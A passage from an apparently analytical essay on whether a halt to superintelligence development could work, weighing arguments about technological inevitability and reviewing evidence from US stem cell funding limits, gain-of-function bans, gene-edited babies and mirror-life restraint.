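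Sandberg's chapter examines how far the conjecture can be true. Taken literally, "everything possible will be built" is false, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and there isn't enough time or matter to build them all. Sandberg considers this objection uninteresting and asks instead whether an advanced civilization could develop any significant capability once it, or even one small group within it, wanted to. He mentions the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s. Engineers had mostly built it by 1991, though it could probably have been made with the tools of Babbage's day.

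That example supports the conjecture but also shows how little we can infer from it about timing. Sandberg calls such neglected inventions "sleeping beauties". He takes the conjecture to mean that there is no path dependence over the whole of history, though chance decides a great deal in the meantime. People would have ended up with both vaccines and long sea voyages whichever came first, but he suggests that developing vaccines first could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas after Europeans arrived.

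Bostrom's conjecture assumes only that research as a whole continues, and nobody in this dispute proposes ending all research worldwide. If people halt one dangerous field and continue with everything else, the conjecture still implies that the forbidden capability will arrive one day, perhaps because neighbouring sciences advance until it becomes easy. The conjecture therefore counts against a permanent ban on a single technology, but it is compatible with a fifty-year moratorium.

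Sandberg is alarmed by the implication that if one of the possible technologies that could end civilization turned out to need only cheap, common materials, somebody would probably make it. He reasons that any very large population contains a few people who will do what nearly everyone else refuses to do. But he treats this as a reason for people to cooperate to stop the conjecture from coming true, so he evidently does not regard the conjecture as a law of nature.

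### Competition that overrides preferences

Competition between societies may explain why a society would adopt a technology that most of its people dislike. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this explanation military–economic adaptationism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Societies differ in their tools and in how they organize themselves, and some of these differences make a society richer or stronger in war. The stronger societies conquer their neighbours, outproduce them, or alarm them into copying. Over time, the technologies that bring wealth and power spread even if no one wants the overall result, and people who reject them lose land, influence or independence.

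If Dafoe's mechanism is right, determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. Competition leaves people little choice over centuries and across many societies, but over ten years in one country it may hardly affect which of two designs a company adopts. Scholars who study such decisions therefore tend to find that politics, habit and accident shaped them.

The size of the advantage matters too. If a country that adopts a technology grows by 3% a year and its rival grows by 2%, it gains only about 10% on the rival in ten years and needs about 70 years to double its relative size. The rival could refuse such a technology for a generation without much danger. If the technology raised growth to 10% a year, the doubling would take a little over nine years, and few governments could risk waiting. Barnett and colleagues explain similarly why nobody has cloned humans. They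 think cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage, so the absence of human cloning doesn't yet show whether people can resist a technology that gives a quick advantage.

Competition also weakens when rivals are few, when they can make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it, or when a stronger power protects those who abstain. *Water Above the Ocean* mentions the Amish, who still reject much modern technology. They can do so because the country around them does not try to conquer them, as a feudal neighbour might have done. An independent state with a hostile neighbour is less free to refuse a technology, so the argument that someone else would build it anyway is stronger for AI with military uses than for AI that writes advertisements.

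Even fierce competition selects for what helps a society beat its rivals, which can differ greatly from what helps its people. This selection also works only after a technology has had time to affect which societies win. If the first superintelligence killed everyone, no cautious society would survive to benefit from having refused to build it. Dafoe's mechanism can therefore explain why a race happens, but it gives no reason to think the race will end well.

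### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Competition depends partly on what the competitors expect. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist and historian of technology, argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a technical trend can persist partly because people believe it will. Chipmakers, the usual example, planned for decades around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling about every two years. Each company expected its competitors to keep up, so it spent what it needed to do the same, and the forecast came true.

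Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people across many tasks. They argue that people who think AGI is inevitable feel enormous pressure to build it first. If it does become inevitable, they write, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors believed it was. As in Carlsmith's stag hunt, a government that believes its rival will build AGI may race to build it too, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

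Most of their paper examines whether the confidence is justified. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. In their view, the two sides disagree about three things that technical expertise cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovation will speed up or run into bottlenecks. They cite forecasts from both sides. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to predict that technological progress would become almost vertical by 2025. A century later Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, though he called the forecast notional and accepted that later data could change it. In the United States internet use has passed 90%.

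Fisher and Severini set too high a standard for transformationalists when they require technology to keep progressing exponentially. AI could match people through steady progress. The question about biology also looks less open than it did in January 2025, now that frontier models contribute to research mathematics. Fisher and Severini's warning about overconfidence still holds despite both objections, because even if a model matched people at most tasks, that would not mean people could not have chosen to delay it.

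They do not test whether belief in inevitability makes AI arrive sooner. A company that expects large profits would invest heavily whether or not it thought the result was inevitable, so heavy investment alone can't show whether belief or expected profit caused it. Belief is not enough by itself. Drexler called assemblers almost inevitable in 1986, and many people agreed, but nobody has built one. The argument that belief speeds up a technology is most plausible when the technology is already feasible and mainly needs money and talent, which widespread belief can attract.

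#### The Senate hearings

Belief in inevitability might also discourage legislators from trying to regulate. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this belief in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight, held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped statements from the testimony by theme and noted which understandings of AI recurred.

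She found three that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead its development to protect American values. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" because anyone could obtain the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared the industry to a gold rush. He said of the pause that some experts had requested, "I don't think it's going to happen."

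Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss the pause. Blumenthal's own words fit a simpler explanation, that he saw how much money was at stake and made a political forecast. It is also unclear who influenced whom. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor in the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from that testimony. Both men may have been repeating a cliché.

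The study shows that people voiced these ideas in an influential setting. But Leach does not report how often each theme occurred, or compare what senators heard with their later votes or bills. She also counts the witnesses inconsistently, giving 21 in one place and describing industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants" in another. The hearings therefore cannot show whether talk of inevitability prevented any law, and they are not evidence of whether that talk was correct.

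Leach notices an apparent contradiction in how industry representatives described AI. They called it unstoppable, but also so fragile that strict regulation would stifle it. A witness could consistently believe both if he expected AI to be developed somewhere whatever Congress did, and thought American law would decide whether it was developed in America. He would then be predicting that restricted research moves abroad.

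## What limits on stem cell funding did to the research

Opponents of restriction predict that researchers will take forbidden work elsewhere. American policy on embryonic stem cells gave scholars an unusually good chance to test that prediction. In August 2001 the federal government limited what it would fund in this young field but left similar fields alone, creating a natural experiment in which scholars could compare the affected field with the others. They still disagree about the result, mostly because they counted different papers over different years.

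### The cells and the policy

An embryonic stem cell can keep renewing itself and can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, while most cells in an adult's body can do only one job. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Isolated cells keep multiplying in the laboratory, and biologists call each population a line. They hoped to use these lines to study human development and to grow replacement tissue for diseases such as Parkinson's and diabetes.

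Scientists have to destroy an embryo to derive a stem cell line by Thomson's method, usually one left over from fertility treatment. In *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, Kheriaty describes this as the death of a living human being. He and his coauthor, the law professor Carter Snead, argue that public money should go to other kinds of stem cell research. Supporters of embryonic stem cell research thought the possible cures justified using embryos that clinics would otherwise discard.

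Congress had already restricted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research. According to NIH's *Stem Cell and Developmental Biology Policy*, the agency has been unable since fiscal year 1996 to fund research that creates or destroys human embryos. Thomson therefore used money from a company, Geron. Under President Clinton, government lawyers concluded that NIH could still fund studies of cells that others had derived with other money. NIH invited applications in August 2000 but had made no grants when George W. Bush took office and suspended the process.

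On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. NIH could fund research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not on lines derived after that date. Companies, charities and states could still fund both. The policy was more generous than any before it, since it led to the first federal grants for this research. It was restrictive only compared with what scientists had expected under Clinton's rules, or with what their colleagues in Britain or Israel could do.

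Few American laboratories could ignore the limits on federal funding. Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, put the federal share of spending on academic research at 63%. Scientists who took federal grants but also wanted to study new stem cell lines had to do that work in a separate laboratory, with its own money and staff arrangements.

### How much research went missing

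To measure the policy's effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much stem cell research Americans would have done without it by comparing the field with RNA interference, a technique for silencing chosen genes. They started with 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells that an NIH report of June 2001 had called seminal, and counted the papers that cited them each year up to 2007. They assigned each citing paper to the country of its reprint author, the person who handles requests about it. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference. Both fields took off in the United States in 1998 and excited biologists about equally, but Bush's policy limited only stem cell research, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two.

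Suppose, using invented numbers, that before 2001 Americans wrote as many papers as foreigners in each field. Afterwards, for every 100 foreign papers, they write 90 on RNA interference, because science is growing faster abroad, but only 60 on stem cells. The general trend explains the fall from 100 to 90, so the estimated effect of the policy is the further fall from 90 to 60, a third of the expected output. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two fields would have followed the same path without the policy.

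By this measure, US stem cell output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall at 35–40%, mostly in the first three years.

Two groups of scientists account for much of the recovery. At the 25 leading research universities, output fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. Other American institutions started to fall behind earlier and never quite caught up. Averaged over the period, the shortfall was about 33% at the leading universities and 46% at the other institutions. The second group was Americans who wrote papers with foreign colleagues. Their output dropped in 2001, but after that the policy had no measurable effect on it.

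A policy announced in August 2001 cannot have halved that year's output. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so many papers from 2001 came from work that began before Bush took office. They attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which might explain a decline late in the year but hardly one of that size over the whole year. Something else, perhaps chance in a very small field, probably contributed to the gap in 2001 and may have contributed in later years too.

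The result could also depend on the choice of comparison. Papers citing the early work on RNA interference rose from fewer than 1,000 in 2000 to more than 5,000 in 2004. If Americans took up that technique unusually fast, American stem cell research would look weak by comparison even without the funding limits. Furman and colleagues checked this by comparing stem cell papers with ordinary papers from the same journals. They found a similar fall and recovery, which makes this explanation less likely.

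Furman and colleagues got a weaker result when they used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison instead, with Americans falling behind only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this result because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to the other kinds. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison group and made the shortfall look larger. Blomfield and Vakili (2023) offer a better explanation in *Incentivizing Effort Allocation Through Resource Allocation*. They found that the 2001 limits also reduced American scientists' output in other areas of stem cell research, especially among the ablest scientists. Bush's policy did not change funding for those areas, so if they are right, the restriction did unintended damage, and comparisons between the two kinds of stem cell research understate it.

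### Why other scholars got other answers

Well before Furman's study, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) warned in *An international gap in human ES cell research* that the United States was "falling behind". They read the papers and kept only those whose authors had used or derived human embryonic stem cells, which left 132 up to the end of 2004. The gap between American and foreign output widened after 2002.

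The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Spin* (2006) drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. The magazine, which defended Bush's policy, pointed out that no other country came close to the United States, and that American papers had risen from 3 in 2002 to 20 in 2004. It also credited Americans with 46% of all the papers, misreading Owen-Smith and McCormick's finding that 46% of the *institutions* publishing such work were American. By the magazine's own figures, Americans wrote 30% of the 10 papers in 2002 and 26% of the 77 in 2004, not counting those they wrote with foreign coauthors.

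The New Atlantis was right that the United States led every other single country, but a country can lead the world and still do much less research than it would have done with more money. The magazine also conceded that the limits might slow some research. Its best evidence was that scientists widely used the approved lines, which critics had called nearly useless. Only 19 of the 132 papers used or derived a line that NIH had not approved, so scientists abroad, who were often free to choose, were choosing the same lines as the Americans. They may have done so partly because Wisconsin's cells, which two thirds of the papers used, were easy to get.

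Three later studies covered more papers. Levine counted everything that cited Thomson's 1998 paper. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, searched for keywords and had specialists check the results. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from a longer period and concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research.

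| Study | Papers counted | Period | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen-Smith and McCormick | 132 that used or derived the cells | 1998–2004 | Widening gap behind the rest of the world after 2002 |
| Levine | 1,112 citing Thomson's paper | 1998–2006 | 36% of papers, against 47% for RNA interference |
| Furman and colleagues | Those citing 16 early papers | To 2007 | 35–40% below the expected level, with a later recovery |
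| Moon and Cho | 993 found by keyword | 1998–2008 | Share rose from 22% to 31%, but fell for a time in deriving new lines |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 found by title and abstract | 1999–2010 | 34% of papers, the same as for RNA interference |

Levine's and Furman's results agree more closely than they first appear to. A 36% share means Americans wrote about 56 papers for every 100 by foreigners, and a 47% share means about 89. Fifty-six is 37% below 89, almost exactly Furman's estimate. Both studies relied on citations and on the same comparison field, so neither independently confirms the other.

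Citations cover much more than laboratory work with the cells. Of the 1,392 items Owen-Smith and McCormick found in a citation database, fewer than one in ten reported original research that used human embryonic stem cells. Moon and Cho cite other scholars' suggestion that this explains the dispute. The United States seems to have lost ground in the broader research that drew on Thomson's discovery but kept its place in work with the cells themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, since Owen-Smith and McCormick counted only original research that used the cells and still found a gap.

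The timing of the papers matters at least as much, because Vakili and colleagues found only 42 from the first five years after Thomson's discovery, out of 1,847 in all. Even if the policy had prevented half of the American work in those years, the decade's total would have barely changed. They acknowledge an early lag. Their result is good evidence that the damage did not last, but we can learn little from it about how severe the damage was at first.

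Vakili and colleagues also credited each paper to every country with an author on it. An American who moved half a project to Israel would still add one paper to the American total, so their method is poor at detecting work that partly left the country.

Moon and Cho's most useful finding is that the effect depended on the kind of research. Between 1998–2001 and 2002–2005, the American share of papers on deriving new lines fell from 25% to 14%, while the share on turning stem cells into other cell types rose from 25% to 32%. This fits the policy well, since a laboratory has less reason to derive a line if nobody can study it with a federal grant. The fall is based on very few papers, though, as 25% and 14% are what 2 papers out of 8 and then 5 out of 36 would give. The derivation share for the whole period up to 2008 was 24%, so it must have recovered after 2005.

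Together, the studies make it likely that American stem cell research fell short for a time, with the clearest losses in the work that the policy discouraged most directly. The size of the shortfall is much less certain than a figure such as 35–40% implies. A return to the normal rate also does not make up for the research that scientists did not do in the meantime.

### Companies

Bush's policy placed no limit on companies, but it may have affected them too. Hsini Huang and Simcha Jong followed projects to develop cell therapies, treatments in which doctors give patients living cells. They report in *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (2019) that American firms started fewer projects and abandoned more of them after the policy changed, and that both effects later reversed. Jong explained in Leiden University's *How public money for science leads to new medicines*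 (2019) that companies prefer fields where they expect public money to keep supporting the underlying science. Investors, equipment makers and partners for clinical trials may also stay away, which makes a project harder to finish.

An earlier version, *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014), reports that American companies started 26 projects in 2002 and foreign companies started 5. In 2005 American companies started 10 and foreign companies 24. By 2006 American companies were again starting more projects than foreign ones. Of the projects begun between 2001 and 2003, 92% of the American ones failed, compared with 85% of the foreign ones.

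These figures support a weaker conclusion than Huang and Jong draw. The figures cover every kind of cell therapy, and 43% of the projects used patients' own cells, which the policy did not affect. Huang and Jong regard this as evidence that the damage spread beyond embryonic cells, but a general slump in American biotechnology investment could have produced the same pattern. The difference in failure rates amounts to about 4 of the 52 American projects. In Leiden University's account, the number of projects rose again when President Obama lifted the limits in 2009, three years after American companies had regained their lead.

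### Where the work went

Some of the work continued at the same universities with money from other sources. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several of its scientists ran separate laboratories for work that federal grants could not fund. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for the field roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001. This was possible because the field was cheap enough for a few rich donors to replace federal money. NIH spent only about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Furman and colleagues doubt that donors could do the same in a larger field or for less famous universities.

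States later replaced far more money. In 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71, which authorized $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, and several other states set up smaller programmes. In *Who's funding stem cell research?*, Fossett (2007) estimated that NIH was spending about $40 million a year on human embryonic stem cells and that the states were spending more. Vakili and colleagues put the states' contribution in 2007 at $250 million, about six times the NIH figure.

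State money cannot have started the recovery, however, because the recovery Furman describes began in 2004, and no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. Even in 2007, most of the promised state money had not reached laboratories. Private donors and foreign partners better explain the first years of the recovery. Huang and Jong credit the state programmes with reviving company projects by 2006, which makes sense only if companies were responding to the promise of money.

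Once the grants arrived, research became concentrated in the states that paid for it. Until about 2007, publications had grown at similar rates in states with and without programmes. Output then rose steeply in the five states that had started early and fell in those that had no programme. California eventually produced 30% of American publications in the field and Massachusetts 12%. Both states already had strong universities, so the funding doesn't fully explain their share, but the timing suggests that it contributed.

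American scientists also seem to have looked for places with looser rules. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign coauthor, and Americans worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. In the two comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil, where people in the field described American reluctance as their opportunity.

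The evidence shows that some of the lost American research was done elsewhere or with other support, and how that happened. It doesn't show what fraction was replaced. If all of it had moved abroad, foreign output should have risen above its expected level by the same amount. Furman and colleagues detected no change in total stem cell research relative to RNA interference research, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall or a rise.

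Much of the displaced work went to leading universities and to countries such as Britain, which had their own systems of oversight, and it did not generally go to careless researchers. The field's worst scandal did happen in South Korea, which was also expanding its research. Hwang Woo-suk fabricated his claim to have derived stem cell lines matched to particular patients. But nothing suggests that American funding rules caused the fraud.

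California's stem cell programme has outlasted the funding limits that prompted it, and its priorities have changed. *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (Jensen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was also funding gene therapy, and was turning down a highly rated clinical trial because scientific merit alone no longer guaranteed support.

### The reversal and the court case

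Obama ended Bush's limits by executive order in March 2009, and NIH approved the first new lines that December. BioEdge's *New stem cell guidelines too political for scientists* reported that NIH would fund research on lines from spare fertility-clinic embryos if the parents consented and were not paid, but not on lines from cloned embryos. The older law against funding the destruction of embryos stayed in force.

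In 2010 a federal court ruled that Obama's policy broke that law, and temporarily stopped the funding. A survey in the journal *Cell Stem Cell* asked 370 researchers about the effect. According to California Healthline's *Survey*, 50 were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 planned to move away from it, and 44 said uncertainty about policy was impeding their work. At most, these groups made up about a third of the sample. Researchers who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply, and delaying research does not necessarily prevent a discovery.

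The survey does support an idea found in the earlier studies, that a threatened restriction can slow research before it takes effect, or even if it never does. Levine noticed that the countries doing less stem cell research than expected often had long, unresolved political arguments about it, even where the current law was permissive. Furman and colleagues could not separate the effect of Bush's rules from the effect of not knowing what the rules would be. A scientist choosing a subject for the next ten years may avoid one that a court ruling or an election could shut down.

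### Did the limits hasten an alternative?

Supporters of the Bush policy sometimes credit it with pushing scientists toward cells that require no embryo. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which behave much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 it did the same with human cells. If the funding limits led to these cells sooner, they were impressively successful at steering research toward a substitute that most objectors could accept.

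The funding limits may have pushed scientists to make stem cells without embryos, but the case for this is weak. Thomson's group in Wisconsin, which worked under the American rules, made human cells this way at about the same time as Yamanaka's. Levine, writing soon afterwards, described such methods as a possible way around the ethical problem. But Yamanaka did not depend on American grants. Japan had its own controversy and bureaucratic obstacles, so the general dispute over embryos may have mattered more than Bush's limits. Scientists also had a strong medical reason to want these cells, because they can make them from a patient's own tissue.

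The best statistical evidence weighs slightly against the idea that the funding limits pushed American scientists toward alternatives. Such a shift should have raised their output in other kinds of stem cell research, but Blomfield and Vakili found that it fell. This doesn't settle the question, because one breakthrough can matter more than hundreds of ordinary papers. But it is a reason not to assume that closing one line of research sends the same effort into a safer one.

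### The policy in 2025 and 2026

Obama's rules remained in force through 2025. On 23 January 2026, NIH stopped considering new lines while it reviewed whether researchers still needed embryonic stem cells, and it invited public comments until 24 April (NIH, 2026). Scientists may still use the 503 lines that NIH already approved, but federal money still cannot pay for deriving new ones.

Like Bush's policy, this one funds work on old lines but not new ones, though its effect is probably much smaller. When Owen-Smith and McCormick wrote, only about 22 approved lines were available, roughly a twentieth of today's number. There is now little demand for more, and the last line was added to the list in December 2023. NIH funding for embryonic stem cell research has been flat since 2019, while funding for induced pluripotent cells has kept growing.

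Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* quotes the International Society for Stem Cell Research as saying that possible new limits "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", since federal money already cannot pay for that. This is too strong, because federal grants for studying new lines give private laboratories a reason to derive them. But the society is right about the 503 existing lines. The embryos they came from have already been destroyed, so a ban on studying the cells could only express disapproval or discourage future work.

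### From a funding condition to a ban

Both sides of the argument about halting AI could cite this case. Opponents of a halt could argue that restriction fails because researchers got around the limits within a few years, while supporters could argue that it works because a mild rule in one country cut output by more than a third. The opponents' argument ignores how much the policy allowed. Bush had left Harvard's donors and California's voters free to pay for the research, so they were not defying him when they did. First Things' *Harvard Stem Cell Advisory Board Chair Bemoans Democratic Messiness of Science Funding* (2011) complained that even a Harvard professor had confused losing federal money with a ban. Citing the recovery as evidence that bans are futile repeats that mistake.

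Better evidence about actual prohibitions comes from abroad. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, France and Italy, that constrained human embryonic stem cell research, typically by making much of it illegal. These countries produced 25% of the world's papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. The classification is debatable, particularly for Japan, which Moon and Cho count as permissive. Without Japan the figures are about 15% and 7%, so the gap remains. The American share was the same in both fields.

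Legal limits therefore seem to have reduced research in the countries that adopted them by more than half over a decade, without the recovery that followed Bush's policy. Some of the difference probably comes from public attitudes, since a country that forbids such work may also have fewer scientists who want to do it. The field still flourished, because 34 other countries allowed the research and produced more than half of the papers. No worldwide ban was ever tested, so this case cannot show whether one would hold.

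A large cut in one country can also delay a discovery only slightly. Suppose Americans make 47% of the world's attempts at a discovery, and a restriction permanently eliminates 40% of those. The world then makes about 19% fewer attempts. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, a discovery that would have taken 5 years on average now takes a little over 6. The delay would be shorter if some of the lost work moved elsewhere.

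Unlike with stem cell research, a funding condition would have almost no effect on frontier AI, because companies and their investors, rather than government grants, pay for the largest models. But if a law stopped those companies, no university donor could replace the billions they spend, whereas Harvard's donors were able to replace a few million dollars from NIH.

Bush's funding limits also had a different purpose from a halt on superintelligence. He had said that public money should not support "the further destruction of human life". His policy could achieve that even if every experiment went ahead with private money, and its defenders at The New Atlantis would have kept it even if it had crippled American science. A halt on superintelligence would be much harder to make effective, because its advocates believe it would fail if even one project anywhere succeeded.

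## What other restrictions on technology achieved

Governments and scientists have tried much stronger measures than Bush's limits on stem cell funding, from voluntary moratoriums to treaties. Two researchers have collected cases where people held back from a technology that looked valuable.

### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at the University of Cambridge, introduced his survey of technological restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. In an online comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

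The list is broader than the definition, since it includes long delays that nobody chose. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Most of the deliberate refusals involved weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon.

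Some of Maas's explanations are doubtful. He says early electric cars lost to petrol cars because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the batteries of the time stored too little energy for long journeys, and that seems enough to explain the loss. He also includes Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit, among his examples. But the Americans did launch the needles in 1963, and they lost interest because communications satellites proved better.

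Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish, and finds only "a few cases" in which treaties, public pressure or worries about risk seem to have been decisive. He also doubts that AI will be as easy to restrain. Past projects were easier to cancel when they would make no profit until they were finished, belonged to one institution, or disgusted the public.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of advanced AI, used a narrower definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This excludes projects that people dropped because they were unprofitable or dangerous to their makers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that Heninger investigated, with rough estimates of what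 people gave up:

- Geoengineering, in this case cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight: $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power, in some countries: $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine: $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid pandemic.

His colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the project in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* and was more cautious about the figures. His biggest doubt is whether Pfizer would have received the money. A faster trial might have saved many thousands of lives, but Pfizer could hardly have sold many more doses by finishing a month or two early. If so, the company gave up little, and the case barely meets the project's definition.

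Korzekwa offers a good explanation of how a society can refuse a valuable technology. Regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well and rarely suffer for saying no. Scientists also have unusual influence while a field is young. For decades, a taboo kept most climate scientists away from geoengineering. A prominent scientist broke it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold. Activists kept blocking experiments even after the taboo on discussing the subject had ended.

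### Gene splicing and dangerous viruses

The best-known scientific moratorium began in July 1974. Biologists had just learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, and they feared they might create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

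NIH turned this agreement into rules for its grant holders in 1976. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the rules still prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA that came from highly pathogenic organisms or contained toxin genes. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

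Nobody is known to have broken the original pause, even though it was a request with no legal force. But complying required little of researchers, since the pause covered only a few kinds of experiment for seven months and they expected to resume their work afterward. Competition soon made the rules that followed harder to keep. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified, and then destroyed the results.

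Biologists have found it much harder to settle the dispute over gain-of-function research, in which they make a virus or other agent more dangerous to study it. Scientists in the United States and the Netherlands had made the deadly H5N1 bird flu much more contagious. Lab Manager recounts that American government laboratories had mishandled samples of anthrax, bird flu, smallpox and Ebola. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH soon exempted several projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials began to review risky proposals one at a time.

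Covid revived the argument over gain-of-function research, because some experts suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The Biden administration tightened oversight in May 2024, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). A year later President Trump ordered a suspension of funding and promised new restrictions within months. In September 2025, Reason reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work.

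The new rules finally came in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home or abroad. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called this the first explicit prohibition.

The ban applies to projects that meet two conditions. A project must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as helping an agent spread, infect new hosts or resist treatment, and it must be capable of "significant negative societal consequences". Older rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but the new ones can apply to any biological agent, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains. Ordinary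 virology often changes which hosts a virus can infect, so much depends on the second condition, which is a matter of judgement. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will confuse people, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Enforcement starts with researchers, who must state in writing whether their own project is dangerous. An independent body reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. Anyone who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and would rather see money spent on safer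 laboratories.

Like Bush's stem cell rules, the policy leaves privately funded research legal. Universities that take federal money must report such work, but the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping it would require new legislation. The policy also allows scientists to design novel agents on a computer, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. Allowing this design work may become important as AI gets better at biology.

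### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls' children could inherit the changes. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2019 a group of scientists that included two pioneers of the editing method called for a worldwide moratorium on the birth of gene-edited children.

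No treaty followed, but dozens of countries forbid the practice. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials, which has much the same effect as a ban. He Jiankui's experiments produced three children, and nobody has publicly announced another. The norm failed to stop one ambitious man with ordinary laboratory equipment, but it remained in place, and his punishment may have strengthened it. By 2025, American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing, which puts a different kind of pressure on the norm.

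Scientists are trying to prevent anyone from making mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which are like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other organisms that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of them had stopped their own work toward creating mirror cells.

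Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some signatories wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough, because a determined attacker will be hard to stop once the technology is feasible. The American policy of July 2026 took a step toward law with a footnote that includes mirror organisms in the work that federal money may not support.

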